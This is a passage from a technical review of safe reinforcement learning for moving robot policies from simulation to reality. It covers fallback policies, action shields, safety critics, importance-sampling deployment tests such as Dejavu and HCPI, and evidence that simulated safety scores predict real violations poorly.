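The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car, with a task like the one in the SPiDR tests and 60 control steps a second. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions of the whole learning process, the car stayed within its average cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward.

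In a second hardware experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy on recorded data instead. They collected 25,000 real transitions with the simulator-trained policy, then trained a cautious policy on them using uncertainty penalties. When they ran SOOPER with this fallback, the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

In both experiments, the race car had a safe fallback policy from the start. The experiments therefore show that real data can safely recover reward lost to caution, but they do not test what happens when the fallback policy is itself slightly over the limit.

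### Filtering one action at a time

An action filter, or shield, checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces those that look unsafe. The main policy remains in control afterwards, unlike with SOOPER's handover.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for robots with unknown friction, mass, damping, inertia and gravity. The filter predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the outputs of neural networks trained beforehand on recorded runs. A least-squares fit to recent transitions sets the weights in this sum, so the prediction can adapt to a slippery floor without retraining the networks. The policy also receives these weights as an input.

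The filter does nothing when the agent is far from any hazard. When the agent is closer, the filter samples several actions from the policy and predicts the distance to the hazard after each one. It then subtracts a margin for prediction error from each predicted distance and picks at random from the highest-scoring actions that remain safe.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. With 99 recorded errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the bound is the 98th smallest error. The filter subtracts this bound twice from the predicted distance between the robot and the hazard, because both predicted positions can be wrong. If the predicted distance is 12 cm and the bound is 5 cm, 2 cm remain and the action passes. If the floor becomes harder to predict and the bound rises to 7 cm, the same action fails because the filter subtracts 14 cm.

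Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε(1−δ), where δ is the permitted failure rate of the error bound and ε in effect accounts for steps at which the filter finds no safe action. With δ = 2% and ε = 0, up to one step in 50 may be unsafe, which is one per second for a robot that acts 50 times a second. That rate may be acceptable if an unsafe step means brushing against a soft obstacle, but not if it means falling down stairs.

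The 2% is also an average over all steps, while prediction errors may cluster near hazards. If the filter is active at 20% of steps and all the bound's failures occur in those steps, the bound fails at 10% of the steps where it is needed.

The tests used two simulated robots on four tasks each. In training, each hidden parameter ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. For evaluation, Kwon and colleagues added obstacles and drew values outside that range, from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5. The filter, combined with a training term that discourages costly actions, balanced reward and safety better than six other methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The filter was active at 7% to 29% of steps and increased computing time by 5% to 45%. These results come from three training runs per method, with no tests on physical robots.

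### Why one step ahead is too short

Kwon and colleagues usually predict only one or two steps ahead, because errors accumulate over longer predictions. But a filter can still act too late even if its one-step prediction is perfect.

In the earlier example, the machine's real next state is 1.1x + a + 0.01, where a is the action. Suppose x must stay at or below 1, and the motor is weak, so a can only range from −0.05 to 0.05. If x starts at 0.3 and the policy always proposes a = 0, the filter allows the first ten actions because each next state is within the limit. At x = 0.94, the filter applies the strongest correction, a = −0.05, but x still rises to 0.99. No available action can then keep x within the limit on the next step.

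The last chance to recover was eight steps earlier, at x = 0.38. Above 0.4, even the strongest correction cannot stop x from growing. A filter therefore has to keep x from exceeding 0.4, even though the cost begins only above 1.

Finding that boundary takes a longer forecast, over which a small model error matters again. The simulator omits the 0.01 per step, so it puts the point of no return at 0.5 when it is actually at 0.4. From x = 0.45, with the strongest correction applied at every step, the simulated machine recovers, but the real one drifts past 1 after 27 steps.

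Because the filter reads the real state at every step, errors in its earlier predictions do not carry over into its next prediction. The machine's displacement still carries over, and the filter can undo it only while the motors are strong enough.

### Learning to see a fall coming

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a neural network, the safety critic, to predict directly whether a four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without failing, instead of chaining one-step predictions. They train it on simulated runs, labelling each state by what happened afterwards. A filter then makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the predicted safety from dropping too fast.

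That change depends on how the action affects safety, which one version of the method computes by differentiating through the simulator's one-step dynamics. Ju and colleagues warn that a wrong model can then make the filter correct the action in the wrong direction. For example, if the simulated floor has good grip but the real one is icy, the filter may push a sliding foot harder against the floor and worsen the slip. No safety margin fixes this, because a larger correction in the wrong direction does more harm.

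The version Ju and colleagues prefer gives the critic both the state and the action, so it needs no separate dynamics model once deployed. It also performed better under changed conditions. But the critic still learns from simulated falls, so it can repeat the simulator's errors about when a fall becomes unavoidable. They suggest fine-tuning the critic with real data but leave this to future work.

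The filter's treatment of uncertainty is questionable. An ensemble of critics supplies a pessimistic safety estimate, so disagreement makes the filter step in sooner. But disagreement also makes each correction weaker. The size of the correction is

r‖g‖ / (‖g‖² + σ²/λ),

where r is the shortfall in predicted safety, g is the direction in which changing the action raises safety fastest, σ is the ensemble's standard deviation and λ is a fixed weight. With ‖g‖ = λ = 1 and r = 0.2, the correction is 0.2 when the critics agree and 0.1 when σ = 1. This avoids violent reactions to an unreliable signal, but it also allows a larger violation where the robot is least familiar with its situation.

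A filter changes which states the robot visits, so a policy trained without one may reach unfamiliar states once the filter is switched on. Ju and colleagues therefore keep the filter running during training and penalise the policy for actions that the filter has to change.

The experiments used a simulated Unitree Go2 for training, then tested it with random action noise and sudden pushes on flat and uneven ground. A policy trained with domain randomisation alone failed almost every time when action noise was frequent. Adding a filter based on a one-step safety condition helped, but the new filter succeeded most often. Predicting 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked better overall than predicting 50. The longer prediction was harder to learn and made the filter so cautious under changed conditions that it sometimes lowered the success rate.

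### Choosing among policies from the simulator

Another approach uses real data to select a policy instead of correcting individual actions. SafeAPT, a 2022 method by Kaushik and colleagues, starts with a varied collection of policies evolved in simulation. It predicts each policy's reward and safety with two models that start from the simulated results, and it updates both after each trial on the robot. Tangri and Calliess describe the search as safe Bayesian optimisation, which uses such predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next trial.

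One trial can improve the predictions for many similar policies, which helps when a robot can run only a few trials. But the first trials depend heavily on the simulator, and if every policy in the collection is unsafe in reality, selecting among them cannot yield a safe one.

*Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) uses only two policies, one for the task and one that keeps the robot from falling. A safety estimator, much like SOOPER's forecast, predicts what would happen if the robot took one step with the task policy and then switched to the protective one. The new robot starts with the protective policy alone. Over successive trials, the method lowers the safety level required for the task policy to act, until a trial is unsafe. It then does the same for the level required for the task policy to resume control.

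This limits the search to two unsafe trials, which is still unacceptable for a robot that a fall would destroy. The approach also assumes that the protective policy copes with new dynamics better than the task policy. That is plausible when the robot is standing still, but less so when it is already moving fast. The method uses two thresholds because, with only one, the robot often switched back and forth between the policies and reached states unfamiliar to both. SOOPER avoids this switching by never handing control back during a run.

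*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds a laboratory stage between the simulator and the real world. One policy pursues the task, and a backup policy learns from reachability analysis, which identifies the states from which the machine can still avoid failure. For the machine with the weak motor, this analysis puts the boundary at 0.5 in the simulator and 0.4 in reality. In the laboratory, a supervisor blocks unsafe actions while the policies adapt. The method produces a distribution over policies with a probabilistic safety guarantee. Mistakes do less damage in a laboratory, but the training there helps only with the real-world conditions that the laboratory reproduces.

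Other methods prepare for the change in dynamics before any real data arrive. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work as making transfer safe only if the new environment kept the same safety-related dynamics. A sim-to-real gap usually breaks that condition. Zubia and colleagues first make the policy robust in the controlled environment, then prove that the transfer is safe under an assumption they call mild. Their policies stayed safe in tests with changed dynamics.

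*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) trains across many CMDPs and then adapts to a new one without breaking the new one's constraint. It establishes how much data the adaptation needs, and a matching lower bound shows that no method could do substantially better on the same problem. The experiments use grid worlds. The paper leaves open the case where the new environment comes from a different distribution than the training ones, which happens when a simulator omits part of the physics.

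Han and Feng adapt the policy during deployment by inferring a compact description of the real dynamics and adjusting how much risk the policy takes. The safety cost incurred while identifying the dynamics still counts towards the limit.

### When no safe action remains

A filter has to output an action even when every option looks unsafe. In that case, the adaptive shield picks the sampled action with the highest safety score, which may only delay the violation by a step. Its theorem accounts for this through ε. If no safe action is available at 10% of steps, the bound on the share of unsafe steps rises from 2% to 11.8%. The receding-horizon filter instead relaxes its constraint and adds a penalty for doing so, but the penalty does not change the robot's actual danger.

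SOOPER is designed to hand control to a cautious fallback policy before that point. It predicts what would happen if the fallback policy took over from the robot's current state, so it can detect when a car is already going too fast for that policy to stop in time. This works only if the model is accurate enough at speeds the fallback policy never reached on its own.

Some robots can also retrace their movements to escape a developing hazard. *SafeLoop* (2026) monitors a robot arm for such hazards and returns it to an earlier safe position, from which the policy tries again. The program that decides when to go back was transferred from simulation unchanged, while the risk predictor it relies on was fine-tuned on labelled real images. Across three tasks with 25 real runs each, including folding cloth and stacking cups, the method reduced hazards by about 78% without lowering the success rate.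 It depends on the robot being able to retrace its path, so it would not help a walking robot that has begun to topple.

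## Can a policy's real cost be checked before the policy is deployed?

Filters and fallback policies supervise a policy while it runs, but an engineer may also want evidence about a finished policy before giving it control. The simplest check is to run it on the real machine a few times and count the failures.

Suppose each trial fails independently with the same probability f. The probability that n trials all succeed is then (1−f)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on f is the largest value for which this probability is at least 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is 26% after ten trials without a failure and 45% after five. The SPiDR hardware tests used these numbers of trials.

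A bound on the failure rate is different from a bound on expected cost, which is what a CMDP limits. A policy might never fall over and still exceed a limit on joint angles in every run. To bound the expected cost, one needs the size of the costs and the largest cost a run could have. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, that maximum is 100. If every trial has zero cost, the bounds are:

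| Trials, all with zero cost | 95% upper bound on the share of runs with any cost | 95% upper bound on the expected cost return |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45 |
| 10 | 26% | 26 |
| 59 | 5% | 5 |
| 299 | 1% | 1 |

Showing that a policy meets a cost limit of 5 therefore takes 59 cost-free trials, and more if some trials incur a cost. Tangri and Calliess object that these trials require running the policy while its safety is still in doubt. If the policy breaks the robot in one run out of ten, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 59 trials.

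### Estimating the cost from another policy's runs

Many machines already have a controller that engineers trust, such as a slow gait for a walking robot. Engineers can use recordings of that controller to estimate a new policy's cost before deploying it, because the two often choose the same actions with different probabilities. Importance sampling reweights the recorded runs so that their average cost estimates the new policy's cost.

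Suppose a robot takes one corner per run. A slow turn costs 1 on average and a fast turn costs 10. The existing policy turns fast 10% of the time, and the candidate policy would turn fast 30% of the time. Each recorded fast turn gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each slow turn gets a weight of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. In 100 recorded runs with 90 slow turns and 10 fast ones, the weighted average cost is (90 × 0.78 × 1 + 10 × 3 × 10)/100 ≈ 3.7. This matches the candidate's true expected cost, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7, even though the robot never ran the candidate.

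In a longer run, the weight at step t is the product of these ratios for every action so far. Write π for the existing policy and π′ for the candidate. Then

C(π′, p) = E over real runs of π of Σ γᵗ wₜ cₜ, where wₜ = π′(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀) × … × π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ).

The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and real transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of the run's probabilities under the two policies and need not be known. The formula does not use the simulator, so simulator errors cannot bias the estimate, even if the candidate policy came from a very poor simulator. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes this independence from any model as the method's advantage and high variance as its weakness.

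### Small differences multiply over a long run

The average weight is always 1, but the weights spread out as a run gets longer. Suppose the existing policy goes left or right with equal probability at each step, and the candidate goes left 55% of the time. The two ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and their squares average 1.01. The average squared weight after t steps is then 1.01ᵗ, which is 2.7 for 100 steps and about 21,000 for 1,000. Estimating even the average weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 170 runs of 100 steps, or 2.1 million runs of 1,000 steps.

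The problem is harder for robots with many joints. Shifting one joint's target by a tenth of the standard deviation of the policy's random noise also gives an average squared ratio of 1.01. Shifting all 12 joints of a four-legged robot by that much gives about 1.13 per step, which compounds to about 160,000 after 100 steps.

Discounting helps a little, because the importance weights at later steps multiply costs that are discounted more. At γ = 0.99, the squared discount shrinks by about 2% per step, which is enough to offset growth of 1% per step in the mean squared importance weight, but not growth of 13%.

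*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes an estimator that reduces the spread of importance sampling estimates. It predicts returns with a model and uses the importance weights only to correct the model's errors. On the Mountain Car task, this estimator led to much larger policy improvements than plain importance sampling, which could not be used to approve policies far from the existing one.

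### High-confidence policy improvement

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a deployment test based on importance sampling. The method, HCPI, uses a fifth of the recorded runs to search for a candidate policy. It then computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's reward from the remaining runs, and releases the candidate only if the bound reaches a chosen baseline.

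Training favours policies whose costs are underestimated, and splitting the data guards against the same selection effect in the test. Testing even two policies on the same data can double the chance of approving a bad one.

Thomas and colleagues compared an exact bound with two approximate ones, a t-test and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average could vary. On artificial data with rare large values, the exact bound never failed in 100,000 trials, although it was allowed to fail in 5% of them. Because it is so conservative, the exact bound needs more data. On Mountain Car, it allowed an improvement after 900 runs, or 400 with a more careful search, while the bootstrap needed as few as 50.

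The approximate bounds are riskier for costs than for rewards. A sample that misses rare runs with large weights gives an estimate that is too low, which is cautious for reward but dangerous for cost. Suppose an accident with a cost of 100 happens in one of every 200 runs of the existing policy, and the candidate makes it 20 times as likely. The candidate's expected cost is 10. But 100 recorded runs of the existing policy have a 61% chance of containing no accident, and a t-test would then put the upper bound at zero. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a t-test in this way to bound a safety cost.

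The same reversal applies to actions that the existing policy never takes. Importance sampling leaves out whatever they would contribute, which lowers the estimate.

High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI) can run repeatedly, but its guarantee covers only one update at a time. If each update has a 5% chance of releasing a bad policy, the chance of at least one bad release in k updates can be as high as k × 5%, which reaches 100% after 20 updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the original paper, which put this bound at twice the error rate regardless of the number of updates.

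### Dejavu's test

Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess published in November 2026, applies importance sampling to policies trained in a simulator and to a cost limit. One test works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that already runs safely on the real machine.
2. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from that policy and with a penalty for departing from it. Then freeze the candidate.
3. Record runs of the existing policy on the real machine. Compute each run's weighted cost for the candidate, but cap every weight wₜ at a fixed maximum.
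4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the average weighted cost, and add the largest discounted cost that could arise after the recording ends.
5. If the total is within the cost limit, deploy the candidate. If it is not, record more runs and check again, up to a maximum number.

The cap in step 3 is necessary because this kind of confidence bound requires values with a known maximum. In the experiments the cap was about 2.7, so with γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the largest possible weighted cost of a run was about 272.

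Step 5 checks the same candidate again and again. With an ordinary 95% bound, this would give an unsafe candidate many chances to get lucky. Dejavu uses a bound that holds at every sample size at once, which comes from an imaginary bet against the claim that the candidate's cost is at or above the limit. Divide each run's weighted cost by its maximum to get a number Y between 0 and 1, and let m be the cost limit on the same scale. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and each run multiplies it by

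1 + λ(m − Y),

where the bettor chooses the stake, λ, before seeing the run. Runs that cost less than the limit increase the money. If the claim is true, the bet at best breaks even on average, and by Ville's inequality the money then has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. With α = 5%, Dejavu deploys the candidate once the money reaches 20. An unsafe candidate gets that far at most 5% of the time, however often one looks.

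This is slow because the maximum is large. With a cost limit of 5, m is 5/272, or about 0.018. Even if every recorded run has zero cost, each run increases the money by less than 1%, because Dejavu also caps the stake at about one half. At an error level of 1.9%, the level of the first test in the experiments, the candidate passes after about 430 such runs. Testing the candidate directly would take about 78 runs at the same level, but would put the machine at risk.

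### An error budget for unlimited updates

A machine may receive new policies for years, and a fixed error rate for each test would eventually add up to 100%. Dejavu limits the total error probability over the machine's lifetime, to 7.5% in the experiments, and divides it among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, which never add up to more than 1 however many updates there are. A further 2.5% covers the possibility that the first policy was never safe. If the assumptions hold, the probability that any deployed policy ever exceeds the cost limit is at most 10%.

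Using each share of the error budget only once would soon leave almost nothing for new tests, so when a candidate passes, its test's error allowance carries over to the next test. This is valid because the budget only has to cover the first unsafe deployment. If the deployed candidate is safe, passing it was not an error, so the allowance is still available. If the candidate is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests cannot make it fail again. The tenth test in an unbroken series of successes has an error level of 4.2%, compared with 0.07% if allowances did not carry over.

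When a candidate fails, Dejavu keeps the recordings and tests the next candidate on them. It fixes the error levels for the whole series of tests before recording the first run, so the data cannot influence them.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on the three tasks on which they ran SPiDR, with a second simulator standing in for reality and 20 random seeds per task. On the running task, for example, the robot had to stay below 3.21 m/s, and the "real" motors were 10% to 30% stronger than in training. They compared four methods:

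| Method | Where it trains candidates | Test before deployment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO (constrained policy optimisation) | Real environment | None | Highest reward, but often over the cost limit |
| HCPI | Recordings from the real environment | Yes | Safe, but hardly improved |
| SPiDR | Simulator | None | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| Dejavu | Simulator | Yes | Within its error budget, with the most reward of the three safe methods |

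HCPI and Dejavu used similar amounts of real data, but Dejavu also used about four million simulated steps to train each candidate policy. HCPI had to find its candidates using a fifth of its recordings, so the difference in results reflects the value of a simulator as well as a better test.

Unlike SPiDR, Dejavu needed no tuning in the target environments, but it used an average of 9.6 million real steps on the running task. At 50 steps a second, a single robot would take about 53 hours to collect them.

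The experiments are too small to confirm the 10% guarantee directly. Even if none of 20 seeds produced an unsafe deployment, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unsafe deployment would be 14%.

### What a better simulator changes

Simulator quality has no effect on the validity of the test, but it strongly affects how much real data the test needs. The important quantity is the slack, s, the gap between the cost limit and the candidate's average weighted cost. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs before a candidate passes is at least

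2 ln(1/α) × (w − d)/s,

where w is the largest possible weighted cost and d is the cost limit. (This leaves out the cost after the recording ends, which is negligible for runs of 1,000 steps.) If the weighted costs vary a lot between runs, a second bound applies, which grows with 1/s².

Here is what the first bound gives for w = 272, d = 5 and α = 1.9%, assuming the cap on the weights never takes effect:

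| Candidate's real cost return | Slack | Expected runs, at least | Time at 20 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 530 | 3 hours |
| 3 | 2 | 1,060 | 6 hours |
| 4 | 1 | 2,120 | 12 hours |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 10,600 | 59 hours |

Suppose training holds the simulated cost at 3. The test then takes at least 1,060 runs on average if the simulator is accurate, and at least 10,600 if it underestimates the cost by 1.8. If the simulator underestimates the cost by more than 2, the policy is unsafe and passes the test with a probability of at most α.

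The experiments allowed at most 1,024 new runs per test on the running task, where the cost limit was 5, so a safe candidate with a real cost of 4 would often fail. An engineer can avoid this by training with a stricter cost limit in simulation, though this lowers the reward somewhat. A simulator that overestimates the cost has a similar effect, since its candidates pass easily but are more cautious than necessary.

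### Bounded weights, independent runs and unchanging dynamics

The guarantee assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. If one does, capping it lowers the estimated cost, which could make an unsafe policy look safe. Uncapped weights average exactly 1, so a lower average after capping shows that some weights exceeded the cap. In the experiments, the capped weights averaged 0.80 on the running task, 0.92 on the hazard task and 0.98 on the slippery grid, so the assumption failed on all three.

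Tangri and Calliess also bound the error this can cause. If the missing weight were spread evenly over the steps, the test could underestimate the cost return by up to 20 on the running task (where the cost limit was 5), 8 on the hazard task (limit 8), and 1.3 on the grid (limit 1.4). The true bounds are probably smaller, since large weights build up late in a run, when discounting has reduced the costs. Still, the theorem as stated does not cover the experiments, so Dejavu's good record on them is empirical evidence rather than proof.

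Capping each step's ratio separately would be worse. If every ratio were capped at 1, no weight could exceed 1. The candidate's estimated cost could then never exceed the existing policy's cost, so the test could not detect any danger that the candidate adds.

Runs on the slippery grid last 100 steps. If the task continued indefinitely, the formula would add 36.6 to the estimate for costs after the recording ends. No candidate could then meet a limit of 1.4, so the test makes sense on this grid only if costs stop when the run does.

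Another condition is that engineers do not train or choose a candidate policy using the recordings of the current policy that they will test it on, or the results of earlier tests on those recordings. When a candidate fails, engineers would naturally use the recordings to correct the simulator and try again, but they would then need fresh recordings to test the next candidate.

The runs must also be independent and draw their starting states from the same distribution. If a robot's motors warm up over an afternoon, successive runs resemble each other, and 400 of them provide less information than 400 independent ones. Many machines also operate continuously, so each run starts where the last one ended.

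Lastly, the real dynamics must stay the same after the recordings are made. Recordings from a dry summer do not show what a candidate would do on wet floors in winter. The candidate can also cause the change, for example if its harder steps wear down the robot's feet over several weeks. Tangri and Calliess leave both continuous operation and changing dynamics to future work.

### What a simulated safety score predicts

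Safety measurements made in a simulator to avoid expensive real runs can be badly wrong, as matched simulated and real runs in *MANIGUARD* (August 2026) show. *MANIGUARD* tested three vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The two tasks were taking an object out of a cluttered group and opening a drawer without knocking anything over. Each policy did both tasks in the original scene and in scenes with a recoloured target or moved objects. This gave twelve matched conditions, each with 30 simulated and 30 real runs.

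Besides the correlations of 0.91 for success and 0.09 for violations, there was one of 0.88 for safe success, meaning that the robot completed the task without a violation. Adding up the three models gives these counts of unsafe runs:

| Task | Scene | Unsafe simulated runs, out of 90 | Unsafe real runs, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Original | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter | Changed | 0 | 53 |
| Drawer | Original | 27 | 29 |
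| Drawer | Changed | 19 | 37 |

Ninety simulated runs without a violation put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at about 3%. The real rate in the changed clutter scenes was 59%. The trial-count formula is correct, but it applies only to the environment where the trials took place.

On the changed drawer scenes, choosing the model with the fewest unsafe runs in simulation would also have meant choosing the one with the most in reality. The three models had four, six and nine unsafe runs out of 30 in simulation, but 19, 14 and four in reality.

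The high correlation for safe success provides little information about safety. In simulation, at most one run in 30 completed the task unsafely in any condition, so the simulated rate of safe success nearly equals the simulated rate of success and mostly measures the policy's ability to complete the task.

Twelve conditions are too few to show that simulated violations are uninformative in general. A correlation of 0.09 from twelve independent pairs would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. A human operator judged the real violations, while an automatic monitor judged the simulated ones. These differences could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not a gap as large as 0 versus 53.

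### Statistical verification inside a simulator

Some methods attach a formal statistical guarantee to simulated tests. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, start with a small region of initial states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under a linear model of the machine. They train a neural network policy there, then look for failures by testing it on random initial states and disturbances. They use any failures for further training. When a policy passes, they enlarge the region and repeat.

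A policy that passes the test in simulation has a guarantee that, with 99% confidence, it violates a constraint or falls short of its promised performance in at most 1% of scenarios. A fixed sample of 459 scenarios without a failure would be enough for this guarantee. Because all the scenarios come from the simulator, the guarantee covers only the simulated dynamics with the chosen disturbances, not physics that the simulator leaves out.

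Repeated testing weakens the guarantee further. Each round of verification has up to a 1% chance of passing a policy that fails too often. As in HCPI, these chances can add up over many rounds, and the method as described does not divide a fixed total error probability across the rounds.

The tests used a quadrotor and a pole balancing on a cart. The final verified region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The ratios differ because the quadrotor has 12 state variables and the cart has four; in both cases, the region grew by an average of about 57% in each direction. Four other learning methods, all trained with domain randomisation, violated constraints in 7% to 20% of scenarios in the enlarged cart region and 15% to 54% in the enlarged quadrotor region.

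Curcio and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately the real machines reached their targets, with and without a powerful fan blowing on them. The policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions tracked the quadrotor's path most accurately, while the linear controller failed under the fan. These results are encouraging for transfer, but they do not show how often the policy violates a constraint on the real machine. Curcio and colleagues did not test the other learning methods on hardware, so it is unknown whether passing verification predicts which policies transfer.

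Passing verification does not seem to be enough for a policy to transfer. Policies from the first stage of the same training process had also passed, at the same confidence level but on the smaller region. One failed to stabilise the cart-pole, and neither of the two quadrotor policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer. The failures may have begun once the machines were outside the small region, where the guarantee no longer applied, or they may have come from differences in the dynamics, which the guarantee never covered.
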